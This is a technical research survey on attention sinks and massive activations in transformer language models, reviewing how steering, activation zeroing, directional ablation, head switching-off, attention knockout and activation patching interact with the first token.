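The method first runs the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary tasks. At each generated token, it splits the tokens available to a head into focus tokens, the smallest set that holds 80% of the attention, and the tail. It then averages over pairs of a focus token a and a tail token b:

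M = average of (k_a − k_b)(k_a − k_b)ᵀ

The leading eigenvectors of M are the directions in which focus keys differ most from tail keys. SKOP takes enough of them to cover 90% of the total, puts them in the columns of a matrix U, and replaces the steering vector by

r′ = r − U Uᵀ r

The projected vector can still move attention among the focus tokens or within the tail, but it has little effect on how attention is split between the focus tokens and the tail.

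Only some heads need this correction. The method ranks heads by rᵀ M r / ‖r‖², which measures how strongly a vector of a given length would disturb that balance, and projects the vector only in the top 20% of heads.

Blocking every change in attention would be simpler, but it would also block query steering, which acts only by changing attention. When Luo and colleagues removed the main directions of overall variation in the keys, most of the steering effect was gone once those directions accounted for 20% of the variance.

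The selective version works much better. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, at strengths chosen to maximize steering:

| Measure | Unsteered | Query steering | With SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness score | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Power-seeking, rated 1 to 4 | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| School mathematics, % correct | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |
| Average of four capability tests | 59.6 | 26.6 | 55.5 |

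Luo and colleagues report a five- to sevenfold reduction in lost capability while keeping over 95% of the steering effect. The averages in their tables give a reduction of about eightfold for Llama and between four- and fivefold for Gemma 2 9B.

The improvement comes from the direction that SKOP removes, not from weakening the vector. Shortening the vectors in the high-risk heads to the length they have after projection, without changing their direction, gave almost the same truthfulness as SKOP. But the average score on two capability tests was 36.4, compared with 62.6 for SKOP and 72.9 for the unsteered model.

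That direction may largely reflect the sink's key. Luo and colleagues do not discuss sinks, but their definition allows the focus set to include the first position. In a head that puts 97% of its attention on the sink, the focus set is the sink alone, and M describes how the sink's key differs from all the others. Two of their findings fit this reading. First, they chose not to subtract the mean from the key differences because the mean is itself one of the strongest directions, which would be expected if one nearly constant key kept appearing in the focus set. Second, sink keys typically occupy one or two dimensions, and in Gemma, removing just two directions per high-risk head raised the capability average from 12.6 to 43.6, against 57.0 without steering.

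The evidence is circumstantial, since a few directions could also separate meaningful words from filler. Counting how often position 0 falls in the focus set would settle the question and clarify what the damage is. Without projection, the focus set lost at least a tenth of the total attention in 31% of the cases measured, compared with 10% with SKOP, where each case is one head at one generation step. A retrieval head that loses this attention takes less information from the relevant text, while a sink head that loses it writes to the residual stream when it should add almost nothing.

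At least some of the errors look like failures to read the text. Under power-seeking steering, the model wrongly claimed in 11 of 100 answers that a mathematics problem lacked information needed to solve it. With SKOP, it did so in one of 100. One of these problems gave the price of a pizza delivery, but the steered model said the price was unknown. Unwanted output from heads that normally contribute little could also have caused such mistakes, so we can't tell from the errors alone which explanation is right.

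A narrower projection would test the sink's role directly. Let u be the unit vector along the difference between the sink's key and the average ordinary key, and steer with

r′ = r − (r · u) u

This removes one direction per head and leaves the average gap between the sink's logit and the others unchanged. If it recovered most of what SKOP recovers, the damage would occur mainly through the sink.

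### Steering the residual stream

SKOP applies only to query steering. Luo and colleagues leave residual steering, which is more common, to future work. Adding a vector to the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and feed-forward inputs at once, so no single term captures its effect on attention.

The change in the keys creates a complication when an edit skips position 0. If every key moved by the same amount, the change would cancel in the softmax. When the edit skips the sink, the sink's key stays where it is while the others move. Let r_q and r_k be the changes that a vector of unit strength causes in the queries and keys of ordinary tokens, treating those tokens as equal in norm. The gap between the sink's logit and that of token j then changes by

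[λ r_q · (k_0 − k_j) − λ (q_t + λ r_q) · r_k] / √d

The second term arises because steering moves the other tokens' keys but not the sink's. It can raise or lower the sink's share of attention, depending on the query. Steering the first position as well would reduce this term only slightly in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, where the first token's norm is so large that its key would move only about a fourteenth as far as the others. Attention to the sink changes whether or not the first position is steered.

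These shifts may matter little for the intended effect of residual steering. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3 8B toward or away from refusing requests by adding a steering vector at every token. They repeated the runs with all attention weights, including those on the sink, frozen as they were without steering. This reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% on average, while freezing the value vectors instead reduced it by 64%.

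In a head that puts 97% of its attention on a sink whose value barely changes, only about 3% of the change in the other value vectors reaches the output. Freezing the attention keeps that fraction at 3%, so the heads that carry the refusal signal must mostly be ones that already attend to ordinary tokens without steering.

The result is good evidence that attention shifts are not the main cause of refusal steering, but it covers one behavior and measures only whether steering succeeds. Reduced attention to the sink could contribute almost nothing to refusal and still impair the model's arithmetic. Repeating the run with frozen attention on unrelated tasks would show how much of the damage comes from changes in attention. Freezing only the attention weight on the sink, while letting the steered model divide the rest among the other tokens, would isolate the part that comes from changes in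 attention to the sink.

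## Ablating the first token's activations

Setting a channel to zero at an ordinary token usually changes little, because most values there are already close to zero. A massive activation can have a magnitude in the thousands, so the result of ablating it depends largely on the replacement value.

### Zero and the mean as replacement values

Mingjie Sun and colleagues ran the central experiment in 2024 on Llama 2 7B, which has at most four massive activations per text. They changed these values once, after the second layer, where they first appear, and let the rest of the run continue normally. They then did the same after the fourth layer of the 13B model.

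| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B | Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B | Set to their means | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these tasks, so zeroing a handful of activations reduced the models to roughly chance performance. The infinite perplexity is probably a numerical overflow, since softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* repeated the test on the 7B model and measured a perplexity of 8,115, which is still far too high for a usable model.

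The largest value in the 7B model averages 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of 141, so zero is 18 standard deviations from the mean. In the 13B model, it is 88 standard deviations away. Later layers never received values that extreme in training, whereas the mean is a typical value. The two results show that the model depends on these values being large but makes little use of their variation.

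As a control, the researchers zeroed the same number of median-sized values, which did no harm, so editing four values is not enough by itself to break the model. But zeroing a median-sized value moves it by only 0.2, so the control can't show whether the massive channels are special or whether a shift of 2,557 in any channel would be just as harmful. Adding 2,557 to an ordinary channel would be a fairer comparison.

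Mean ablation at position 0 changes nothing when every prompt starts with the same BOS token, because each value there already equals its mean. Swapping in the BOS state from another prompt also changes nothing. Mingjie Sun and colleagues left BOS out, so their first tokens varied and the result of mean ablation was informative.

Their vision experiments are a better test of whether a whole token can be constant, because vision transformers have no causal mask and any token can collect information about the image. Some of these models include extra "register" tokens, which behave much like sinks. The researchers replaced all register features after every layer with their averages over 10,000 images, and ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four models.

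### How normalization amplifies the damage

Zeroing the massive activations also changes how the next block reads every other channel of that token. Take the invented state from the first section, with 1,000 and 500 in two of its 4,096 channels and values around 1 in the rest. Since the normalized length is fixed, shrinking the two large values makes all the others grow:

| Share of the massive activations kept | Size of an ordinary channel after normalization | Angle by which the state turns |
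|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.06 | 0° |
| 50% | 0.11 | 3° |
| 10% | 0.50 | 27° |
| 1% | 0.99 | 77° |
| 0% | 1.00 | 87° |

Halving the massive activations barely changes the direction of the first token's state, so partial ablation can look harmless until most of the activation is gone. Removing them completely makes the ordinary channels about 17 times as large in the block's input, which gives the first token a key and a value much like any other token's. Heads then lose the position they use for no-op attention, and any attention still on the first token brings in content.

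### Models that tolerate zeroing

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* extended the test to 18 models, with BOS included. One of them, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations. The other 17 varied enormously:

| WikiText perplexity after zeroing | Models |
|---|---|
| Rises by at most 11% | GPT-2, Phi-2, Phi-4, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-2-11B, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 1B and 12B |
| Rises 10- to 25-fold | Falcon-7B, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B |
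| Rises to several thousand or far more | Llama 2 7B, Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma 7B |

A model's size and family don't reliably predict whether it tolerates zeroing. Gemma 3 tolerates it at 1 and 12 billion parameters but not at 4 billion, although even the 1B model's perplexity on books rose by 27%. The study found no clear indicator of which models would break, only a weak tendency for damage to be worse in models whose massive activations rise abruptly in the first few layers, stay flat, and fall abruptly near the end. Gemma 7B is an exception, because its activations peak in the last layer.

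Some of the models that tolerate the ablation may do so because later layers restore the zeroed values. The test zeroes the values only once, where they first appear. In Llama 2 7B, a single block writes them, so later layers don't restore them. In Phi-2 and OPT they build up over many layers, and in Falcon-2-11B they build up in several steps, so later layers could replace much of what the edit removed.

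Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give some support to this explanation. Removing a single block's output at BOS was enough to prevent the sink in Llama 3 8B, but Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build their massive activations in more than one stage. Removing one stage only partly reversed the compression of the states, while removing all the stages eliminated it. A model that still works after a single zeroing may therefore still depend on its massive activations. Zeroing them after every layer would be a stronger test.

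In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) held three massive channels of Llama 3 8B at fixed values throughout the network, and the sink disappeared. A measure of how far attention can temporarily amplify differences between tokens rose from 1.4 to 7.4, which fits the view that sinks limit mixing. Li concludes that GPT-2 and Pythia achieve the same effects by other means. If so, a model can tolerate zeroing for reasons other than repair.

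Zeroing the massive activations also has a different effect from removing the BOS token. In Gemma 2 9B, zeroing them raised perplexity from 6.4 to 7.1, while removing BOS raised it to 123. In Gemma 2 2B, zeroing was more harmful, with a perplexity of 102 compared with 57 without BOS. A mild result from one intervention therefore doesn't mean the other is safe.

### Changing the trigger instead of the activations

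Mao and colleagues intervened one step earlier, on the input that triggers the massive activations. They ran Llama-3.2-1B on ten sentences and overwrote only the first token's value in channel 894, just before the feed-forward block that creates these activations. They then measured the first token's sink score in the next layer's attention.

| Value in channel 894 | Sink score |
|---|---|
| 8.8 (average without intervention) | 0.89 |
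| −2.5 or higher | About 0.89 |
| −7.5 or lower | About 0.46 |

The response changes abruptly rather than gradually, and this was consistent across the ten sentences. Zero lies on the flat part of the curve, so setting the channel to zero would have made it look unrelated to the sink. Sweeping the channel through a range of values revealed its effect.

The remaining score of 0.46 also overstates how much of the sink survives, because a head that spreads its attention evenly across a ten-token sentence would give the first token a score of 0.29.

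The sweep suggests that channel 894 does not control massive activations alone. In the earlier example, ordinary tokens had values between about −0.8 and 1.0 in that channel and no massive activations, yet the first token kept its sink when its value was in that range, so its other channels must contribute. Suppose they add as much as 5 units of channel 894 would, so the output grows with (c + 5)², where c is the value in channel 894. Lowering c from 8.8 to 0 would then cut the massive activations to 13% of their normal size. In the invented state above, that would turn the vector by only about 20 degrees, so the sink could well survive. Once c fell below −5, the gate in the feed-forward block would close and the massive activations would vanish. This account fits the position of the step, and it agrees better than the single-channel explanation with the general trigger direction that Shangwen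 Sun and colleagues describe.

### The massive channel in GPT-2

GPT-2 small has its largest massive activation, about 3,000, in channel 447. On a short prompt, raising this value slightly after normalization increased attention to BOS for 99.9% of head-position pairs in layers 4 to 11. Lowering it had the opposite effect. A clean test requires editing the value after normalization, because GPT-2's normalization also subtracts the average over all channels. Zeroing the raw value would shift that average by about 3.9 and so alter all 767 other channels.

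Ran-Milo and colleagues left the activations alone and zeroed the three columns of the key matrices that correspond to the massive channels. This weakened the sink, while zeroing three random columns had almost no effect. The result is hard to reconcile with Li's view that GPT-2 produces its sink elsewhere, but the two edits differ. Editing the key weights directly changes only the keys that attention heads match against, whereas clamping the channels changes the input to every block.

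GPT-2's attention to the sink thus seems to depend on its massive channels, but zeroing the massive activations raised its perplexity only from 30.4 to 30.6. Either later layers restored the activations, or the model predicts text nearly as well with a weaker sink. Measuring the sink score and perplexity in the same run would show which explanation is right.

### Removing the weights that create massive activations

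Oh and colleagues ablated the weights that produce the massive activations. A feed-forward block first computes thousands of intermediate values, each from one row in each of its two input matrices. The researchers ran BOS through the block that creates its massive activations, found the five largest intermediate values, and zeroed the rows that produce them. In Llama 3 8B, these rows contain about 0.0005% of the model's parameters. In a second experiment, they kept those rows and zeroed all the others in the same two matrices.

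| Model | Measure | Unchanged | Five largest zeroed | Only five largest kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Perplexity | 8.2 | 123 | 21 |
| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Perplexity | 5.4 | 7,707 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | Accuracy | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Perplexity | 3.6 | 1,135 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Accuracy | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

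The reverse experiment zeroes thousands of times more weights but does far less damage, raising perplexity from 8.2 to 21. Creating massive activations therefore seems to be the most important thing this block does in Llama, though the increase shows that its other functions matter too.

The number of rows that must be zeroed to cause damage varies by model. Zeroing three noticeably degrades Llama models, and zeroing five makes Mistral break down. Mixtral sends each token to a few of its specialized feed-forward networks, called experts. Zeroing 50 rows in the expert that handles BOS reduced Mixtral's accuracy considerably but did not eliminate it.

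Weights apply at every position, so ablating them also prevents massive activations at a full stop or a second BOS. This ablation therefore can't show by itself that the harm comes from the first token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran a more specific test by removing the block's output at BOS alone.

### Removing directions that seem irrelevant to the output

An ablation can destroy the sink without targeting massive activations. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied directions that have little direct effect on a model's predictions. The last step of a language model multiplies the final state by an unembedding matrix to score each vocabulary item. A singular value decomposition of this matrix ranks the directions of the residual stream by how strongly they affect those scores. Cancedda calls the weakest 5% "dark" because they barely show up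 in common interpretability tools that translate states into vocabulary scores.

In Llama 2 13B, the feed-forward block of the fourth layer writes the large BOS vector almost entirely into the dark directions. When Cancedda filtered the residual stream after that layer, even a mild filter that removed these directions raised the loss significantly, although they look safe to remove.

Two further experiments traced the damage to the first token. One replaced each token's filtered components with those from the same position in another prompt. This changed every token except BOS, whose state is the same in both prompts, and restoring the dark directions no longer brought a sudden improvement. The other filtered only BOS, and the sudden improvement returned. Together, the experiments come close to comparing edits to only the sinks with edits to everything else, but the first gave ordinary tokens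 realistic replacement values while the second set BOS's filtered components to zero. Removing the dark directions from every token except BOS would have been a cleaner test.

Cancedda then designed a filter that keeps the dark 5% and removes directions just above it in the ranking. Applied after layer 12, this filter removed a quarter of all directions and raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74, a 31% increase in perplexity, but the model continued to work. In generated samples, filters that removed dark directions often made the model repeat itself, possibly because attention heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens. A filter that removed random directions also produced repetition in one example, so repetition alone doesn't show that a sink is missing.

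### Whether the key or the value causes the damage

Zeroing the massive activations changes the sink's key and its value vector together, and either change could harm the model.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) helps to separate massive activations from the attention sink. It found that, with massive activations entirely suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector could bring the attention sink back. In the paper's theory, the sink reduces mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations reduce mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens.

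Massive activations therefore can't be strictly necessary for attracting attention, even though removing them makes the attention disappear. The loss may be partly indirect. If many heads attend to a first token that has an ordinary value vector, they add that vector to every later token. This changes the queries in the following layers, which may then match the first token's key less well. Removing the value vector would prevent this change.

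But the indirect route can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment on channel 894, the sink score had already fallen to 0.46 in the first attention block after the edit, before any altered value vector could affect a query, so the change in the key must have caused that drop directly.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar separation in models trained with gates on the value vectors. The gates eliminated massive activations, but the sinks remained. A gate can shrink the sink's value vector by itself, so massive activations are less necessary for that purpose.

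Zeroing the massive activations in a trained Llama model, and also the first token's value vectors in all later layers, would help locate the source of the damage. If perplexity recovered, most of the harm would have come from unwanted content in those value vectors. Zeroing the value vectors alone should do little where they are already small. In a small model from *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), zeroing them left the error at 0.019, while redirecting attention away from the sink raised it to 0.144. But small value vectors are not always neutral. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that the sink's value vectors systematically point against those of meaningful tokens.

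### Removing a concept's direction from every token

Directional ablation removes whatever part of a state lies along a chosen direction, such as one that separates harmful from harmless requests. For a direction r of length 1, the new state is

h′ = h − (r · h) r

The method usually takes the direction to be the difference between two groups' mean states, as *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes. The model may not be able to use the edited state. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that the method made a model based on RWKV, a recurrent architecture, produce nonsense. RWKV does not use softmax attention, so ordinary attention sinks can't explain that failure, but they add a further risk in transformers.

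Consider a first token with 2,557 in one massive channel and much smaller values elsewhere. If r has the entry r_k in that channel, the ablation removes a fraction r_k² of the massive activation. It also changes all the other channels in which r has an entry:

| Entry of r in the massive channel | Removed from that channel | Length of the change in other channels | Angle by which the state turns |
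|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 (0.25%) | 128 | 3° |
| 0.3 | 230 (9%) | 732 | 17° |
| 0.7 | 1,253 (49%) | 1,278 | 44° |

With an entry of 0.05, the massive activation is almost unchanged, but the change across the other channels has length 128. A state with the median value of 0.2 in each of 4,096 channels would have a length of only 13. Normalization shrinks the change, and the state turns by only 3 degrees. Even so, under the earlier assumptions about a head that puts 97% of its attention on the sink, the sink would contribute about 5% of a normal value vector, compared with 3% from all ordinary tokens combined.

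That contribution may also distort the experiment, because it changes the other channels along the concept direction r. If r has the same sign as the massive activation in the massive activation's channel, the ablation adds the opposite of the concept to the sink's other channels, and heads could pass it on to every later token. If the signs differ, the ablation adds the concept it was supposed to remove, and heads could pass that on.

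A direction is most likely to have an entry as large as 0.7 when the data used to estimate it include the first position. In Llama 2 7B, the two massive activations at the first token give its state a length of about 2,970. If one group's prompts have 10 tokens and the other's have 20, as in the earlier probing example, averaging over each prompt leaves a twentieth of that state in the difference between the means, a vector of length 148. If the real difference between the groups has length 10 and is perpendicular to this vector, the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.998 with the first token's state. Ablating the direction removes more than 99% of the massive activations, which is nearly the same as zeroing them. The model would collapse, and the researcher might conclude that it can't function without the concept.

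Estimating the direction only from the last prompt token avoids this error, but the direction's entries are still worth checking for unusually large values. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found between one and eight such entries in refusal directions estimated at the last token, with one in Phi-4-Mini and eight in Qwen3-4B. These entries may not be in massive channels, but checking whether they are takes only a few lines of code.

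The simplest way to protect the sinks is to exclude them from the ablation. Replacing the component along r with its mean, rather than removing it, works only if the mean is computed from the sink's own activations, because the mean over ordinary tokens would be nearly as far from the sink's normal value as zero is. Some implementations build the projection into the model's weights, where it applies to every token. In that case, setting r's entries in the massive channels to zero and rescaling r to length 1 keeps the ablation from acting on the massive activations.

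## Switching off heads, cutting attention and patching between prompts

Ablating massive activations changes the first token's own state. Researchers can also leave that state alone and change how attention heads use it. Three interventions that seem to take the first token out of a head's calculation have different effects in a typical sink head. Setting the head's output to zero is nearly harmless, but blocking the head from attending to the sink does serious damage. The effect of replacing the value vector at the sink depends on the replacement.

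### Why blocking attention differs from zeroing

Let a be the attention weight that a token places on the sink and v_0 the sink's value vector. Let v̄ be the average of the other value vectors, weighted as the head would weight them if the sink were absent. The head's output is then

o = a v_0 + (1 − a) v̄

The edits change this output as follows. The last column uses the head from the first section, where a is 0.97, and assumes that v_0 is zero:

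| Edit | New output | Change in the output | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the head's output to zero | 0 | −a v_0 − (1 − a) v̄ | 3% of v̄ |
| Set the sink's value to zero | (1 − a) v̄ | −a v_0 | None |
| Put an ordinary value v at the sink | a v + (1 − a) v̄ | a (v − v_0) | 97% of v |
| Block attention to the sink | v̄ | a (v̄ − v_0) | 97% of v̄ |

Blocking attention to the first token is so disruptive because softmax redistributes the sink's weight to tokens that carry content. If the first token's value vector, v_0, has a norm typical of other value vectors, zeroing it also removes most of the head's output. An attention map shows the first token's weight, a, but not v_0, so you can't use the map alone to determine which edits are safe.

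### No-op sinks and broadcast sinks

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, by Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, focuses on this ambiguity between two uses of a sink. In an adaptive no-op, the sink's value vector is close to zero, and the head attends to the sink only at tokens where the head should add nothing. In a broadcast, the sink's value vector has an ordinary length, and the head adds roughly the same vector to every token that attends to the sink.

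Two measurements separate them. One is the norm of the sink's value vector divided by the mean norm of the other value vectors in the head. When Fesser and colleagues counted sinks, they classed a ratio of at most 0.2 as no-op and at least 0.5 as broadcast. They also prove that a head can't achieve a small output with a large sink value by cancellation. If the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, the output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then

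‖v_0‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.03, δ = 0.05 and V = 1, the sink's value can't be longer than about 0.08.

The other measurement is the rank of the head's update. Stack the outputs for all tokens as the rows of a matrix with singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on. Its stable rank is

Σ_j σ_j² / σ_1²

This is close to 1 when every row is a multiple of the same vector, as in a broadcast. The norm is still needed because a low rank alone doesn't show that the shared vector came from the sink.

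Both kinds of sink occur in DINOv2-G, a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. No-op sinks cluster in its early and middle layers and broadcast sinks in its deeper ones. Fesser and colleagues then edited sinks of each kind in pretrained vision transformers and measured how much the final patch representations changed:

| Edit | No-op sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little change | Large change |
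| Use the head's average sink value | Little change | Much smaller change than with an ordinary value |
| Use the sink value from another image | Little change | Much smaller change than with an ordinary value |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large change | Large change |
| Remove attention to the sink and rescale the rest | Large change | Large change |

The results in the no-op column match the formulas' predictions. In the broadcast column, a sink value from another image unexpectedly works fairly well. The tested broadcast sinks therefore seem to pass on much the same vector for every image, acting more like a constant bias than carrying information about the particular image.

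In the no-op model, one of the study's small trained models, the head gave the sink 99.3% of its attention at tokens that needed no update and 1.2% at the others. The sink's value had length 0.06, compared with 7.9 for ordinary values. Blocking attention raised the error from 0.019 to 0.144, but putting an ordinary value at the sink raised it to 0.500. The difference makes sense because v̄ averages several unrelated vectors that partly cancel, while a single ordinary value keeps its full length.

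A second model had to pick one of 32 tokens and add a rotated copy of it to every position. Both of its layers put over 90% of their attention on the chosen token. Zeroing that token's value raised the error from 0.05 to 4.4 in the first layer and to 3.1 in the second, so both values looked essential. Fesser and colleagues then replaced each value with the chosen token's value from a different input. In the second layer, this moved the output toward the other input's correct answer, cutting the error against that answer from 1.91 to 0.23. In the first layer, the error only fell to 1.87. The model needed the first layer's value, but that value did not carry the information being copied to every position.

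### How far this carries to language models

The formulas hold for any softmax head, so anyone can apply both measurements to a language model. The share of sinks of each kind is unlikely to be the same there, and even in vision models it depends heavily on the counting rule. In one vision model that Fesser and colleagues trained, the number of no-op sinks per image fell from 0.25 to at most 0.02 when they required every token, rather than 90% of tokens, to place half its attention on the sink.

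The causal mask also limits what a language model can broadcast from position 0, whereas a sink in a vision transformer can draw on the whole image. A fixed BOS token can pass on only a constant vector, though a head can vary how much of it each token receives. Without BOS, the first position can broadcast the identity of the first word, as two heads in Qwen appear to do. A full stop later in the text could broadcast much more, because it can attend to the tokens before it.

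The first token's value vectors are short in Llama 3 8B, which suggests that no-op sinks are common in that model. For heads with such sinks, I expect zeroing the sink's value to have little effect and blocking attention to the sink to be harmful, but the value norm needs to be checked in each head.

### How many heads a model can lose

If a head puts most of its attention on a no-op sink, switching it off should have little effect. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in 14 Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 models in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. They compared 12 ways of scoring a head, based on its attention, its value vectors or its output. For each input, they zeroed the heads whose scores crossed a threshold, so the set of zeroed heads varied from input to input.

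The table gives the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects:

| Model | Chosen by attention to the first token | Chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
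| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The best score for most models was the average norm of a head's output, divided by the average for its layer. The right-hand column slightly overstates the results, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues picked the best score for each model on the same test. On two other multiple-choice tests, PIQA and WinoGrande, the average shares were higher, at 21.4% and 14.5%.

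These shares are far below the share of heads with a sink. In Llama 3.1 8B, 94% of heads meet the usual threshold for a sink at position 0, but the model could lose only 17%. A sink score averages over tokens, so a head can score highly while doing something important at a few of them. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, for example, usually attends to BOS, but zeroing its output everywhere would also remove its effect in the cases where it acts.

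The weak results for first-token attention partly reflect how the study set its thresholds. To select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2 7B Instruct on MMLU, the threshold had to be 0.077. A head that gives only 8% of its attention to the first token is hardly a sink head, so removing it tests little about sinks. Prompts of around 3,000 tokens and additional sinks at other positions help explain the low first-token scores.

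The exact percentages also vary between similar models. On PIQA, first-token attention selected 0% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 31% in its Instruct version, although the study found that fine-tuning barely changed the distribution of scores. For the OLMo model, selecting 15% of heads by output norm required a threshold of 44% to 47% of the layer's average, so some heads labelled "inactive" were still writing substantial vectors.

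Multiple-choice tests need only one prediction at the end of each prompt. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that mistakes do more harm in generation, because wrongly removing one head can change a token and disrupt all the text after it.

### Why a null result is weak evidence

A head that has little effect on one kind of text may matter on another, so testing it on only one kind can make it look useless. In Llama 2 7B, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*) found that head 25 of layer 16, counting from 0, mostly attends to the sink on Wikipedia text but to other tokens on GitHub code. Zeroing the head barely changed the loss on Wikipedia text but raised the loss considerably on code.

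Guo and colleagues reproduced this behavior in a one-layer model. The model had to predict each character from the one before it, except after any of three trigger characters, where it had to copy the character before the trigger. The head attended to BOS at ordinary characters and to the previous position at triggers. Zeroing attention left ordinary predictions intact but made the copying worse than random guessing.

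Switching off a head can seem to have no effect if the head matters only in rare prompts. If it matters in 1% of prompts, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Even if the sample contains one, a rise of 0.5 in the loss on that prompt adds only 0.005 to the average. A better way to find such heads is to measure their largest output over varied text, including code and other languages, rather than their average output on one benchmark. Switching off a head could also have no effect because another head does the same job.

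The sink seems to act as a fixed threshold for this switching. In layer 24 of OLMo-7B, Guo and colleagues tried 128 final tokens and found that their logits for the two sinks varied much less than those for ordinary tokens. A head would then become active when some other key has a higher logit than the nearly constant one for the sink. Blocking attention to the sink removes the threshold, so the head has to write something even when no other key matches well.

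### Attention knockout and the first position

Attention knockout traces where information travels by blocking chosen tokens from attending to others. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used it on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". They set the last token's attention logits for the chosen positions to minus infinity in every head of several consecutive layers, then measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 prompts each.

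Blocking the subject, such as "Beats Music", lowered the probability by up to 60%. But blocking the first position usually lowered it substantially too, whatever token was there. Blocking the subject also blocked the first position when the prompt began with the subject. Otherwise, the first position was grouped with the words that express the relation.

Geva and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the first position left open:

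| Blocked positions | First position also blocked | First position left open |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Up to 60% | Up to 40% |
| Other words, GPT-J, layers 5 to 20 | About 20% | Less than 5% |

Information from the relation still reached the last token in earlier layers than information from the subject, so the main finding held, but the effects were smaller. In the second row, at least three quarters of the apparent effect disappeared once the last token could attend to the first position.

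Another of their tests suggests that the first position contributed no facts. They counted how often an attention block's update to the last token pointed to the model's answer more strongly than to any other vocabulary item. This happened in at least one layer for 68% of prompts in GPT-2 and 77% in GPT-J, but never when the last token could attend only to the first position. Blocking attention to the first position still lowered the answer's probability, as expected if that position acts as a sink.

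A knockout is more selective if it leaves attention to the sink unblocked. In the head with logits of 5, 1, 0 and 0, blocking position 1 raises the sink's weight from 96.9% to 98.7% and leaves the last two tokens at about 0.7% each. The head loses the blocked information and little else changes. If the edit also blocks the sink, those two tokens rise to 50% each, so the head's output comes entirely from tokens that normally get almost no weight.

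Instead of blocking attention to a token, one can zero its value vector and leave the attention weights unchanged. Geva and colleagues, who block attention, describe this method from Mohebbi and colleagues as having effectively the same blocking effect. The two methods do give similar results for a token that receives little attention. At a no-op sink, however, zeroing the value vector changes almost nothing, while blocking attention redistributes it to other tokens and changes almost the entire output. Running both methods at the first position would show how much of a knockout effect comes from redistributed attention.

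Some later work removes the output of whole blocks instead of cutting single attention links. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) removes the output of each module and concludes that, in Qwen-based models, early attention matters more than feed-forward blocks at the last token of the subject. This method avoids redistributing attention at the edited layer, but it could mislead when a one-token subject opens the prompt in a model without BOS. The subject is then also the first token, so removing an early block's output there could prevent the massive activations from forming, which would look like a loss of factual knowledge.

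### Patching the BOS state

In activation patching, the two prompts typically differ in only a few words, and the result is the change in the probability of an answer:

effect = P(answer with the patch) − P(answer without the patch)

If both prompts begin with the same BOS token, its state is identical in the two runs. Patching it from one run into the other replaces a vector with itself, so the effect is exactly zero at every layer. The same is true of every position before the first word that differs. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) calls patching these positions pointless and drops them from its analysis.

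Patching measures the effect of a difference between prompts, and at BOS there is no difference, so the effect is zero. This doesn't mean that the model can do without the BOS state, since zeroing it can break the model. The guaranteed zero is still a useful check, because an effect larger than rounding error points to misaligned tokens, padding, or a BOS missing from one prompt.

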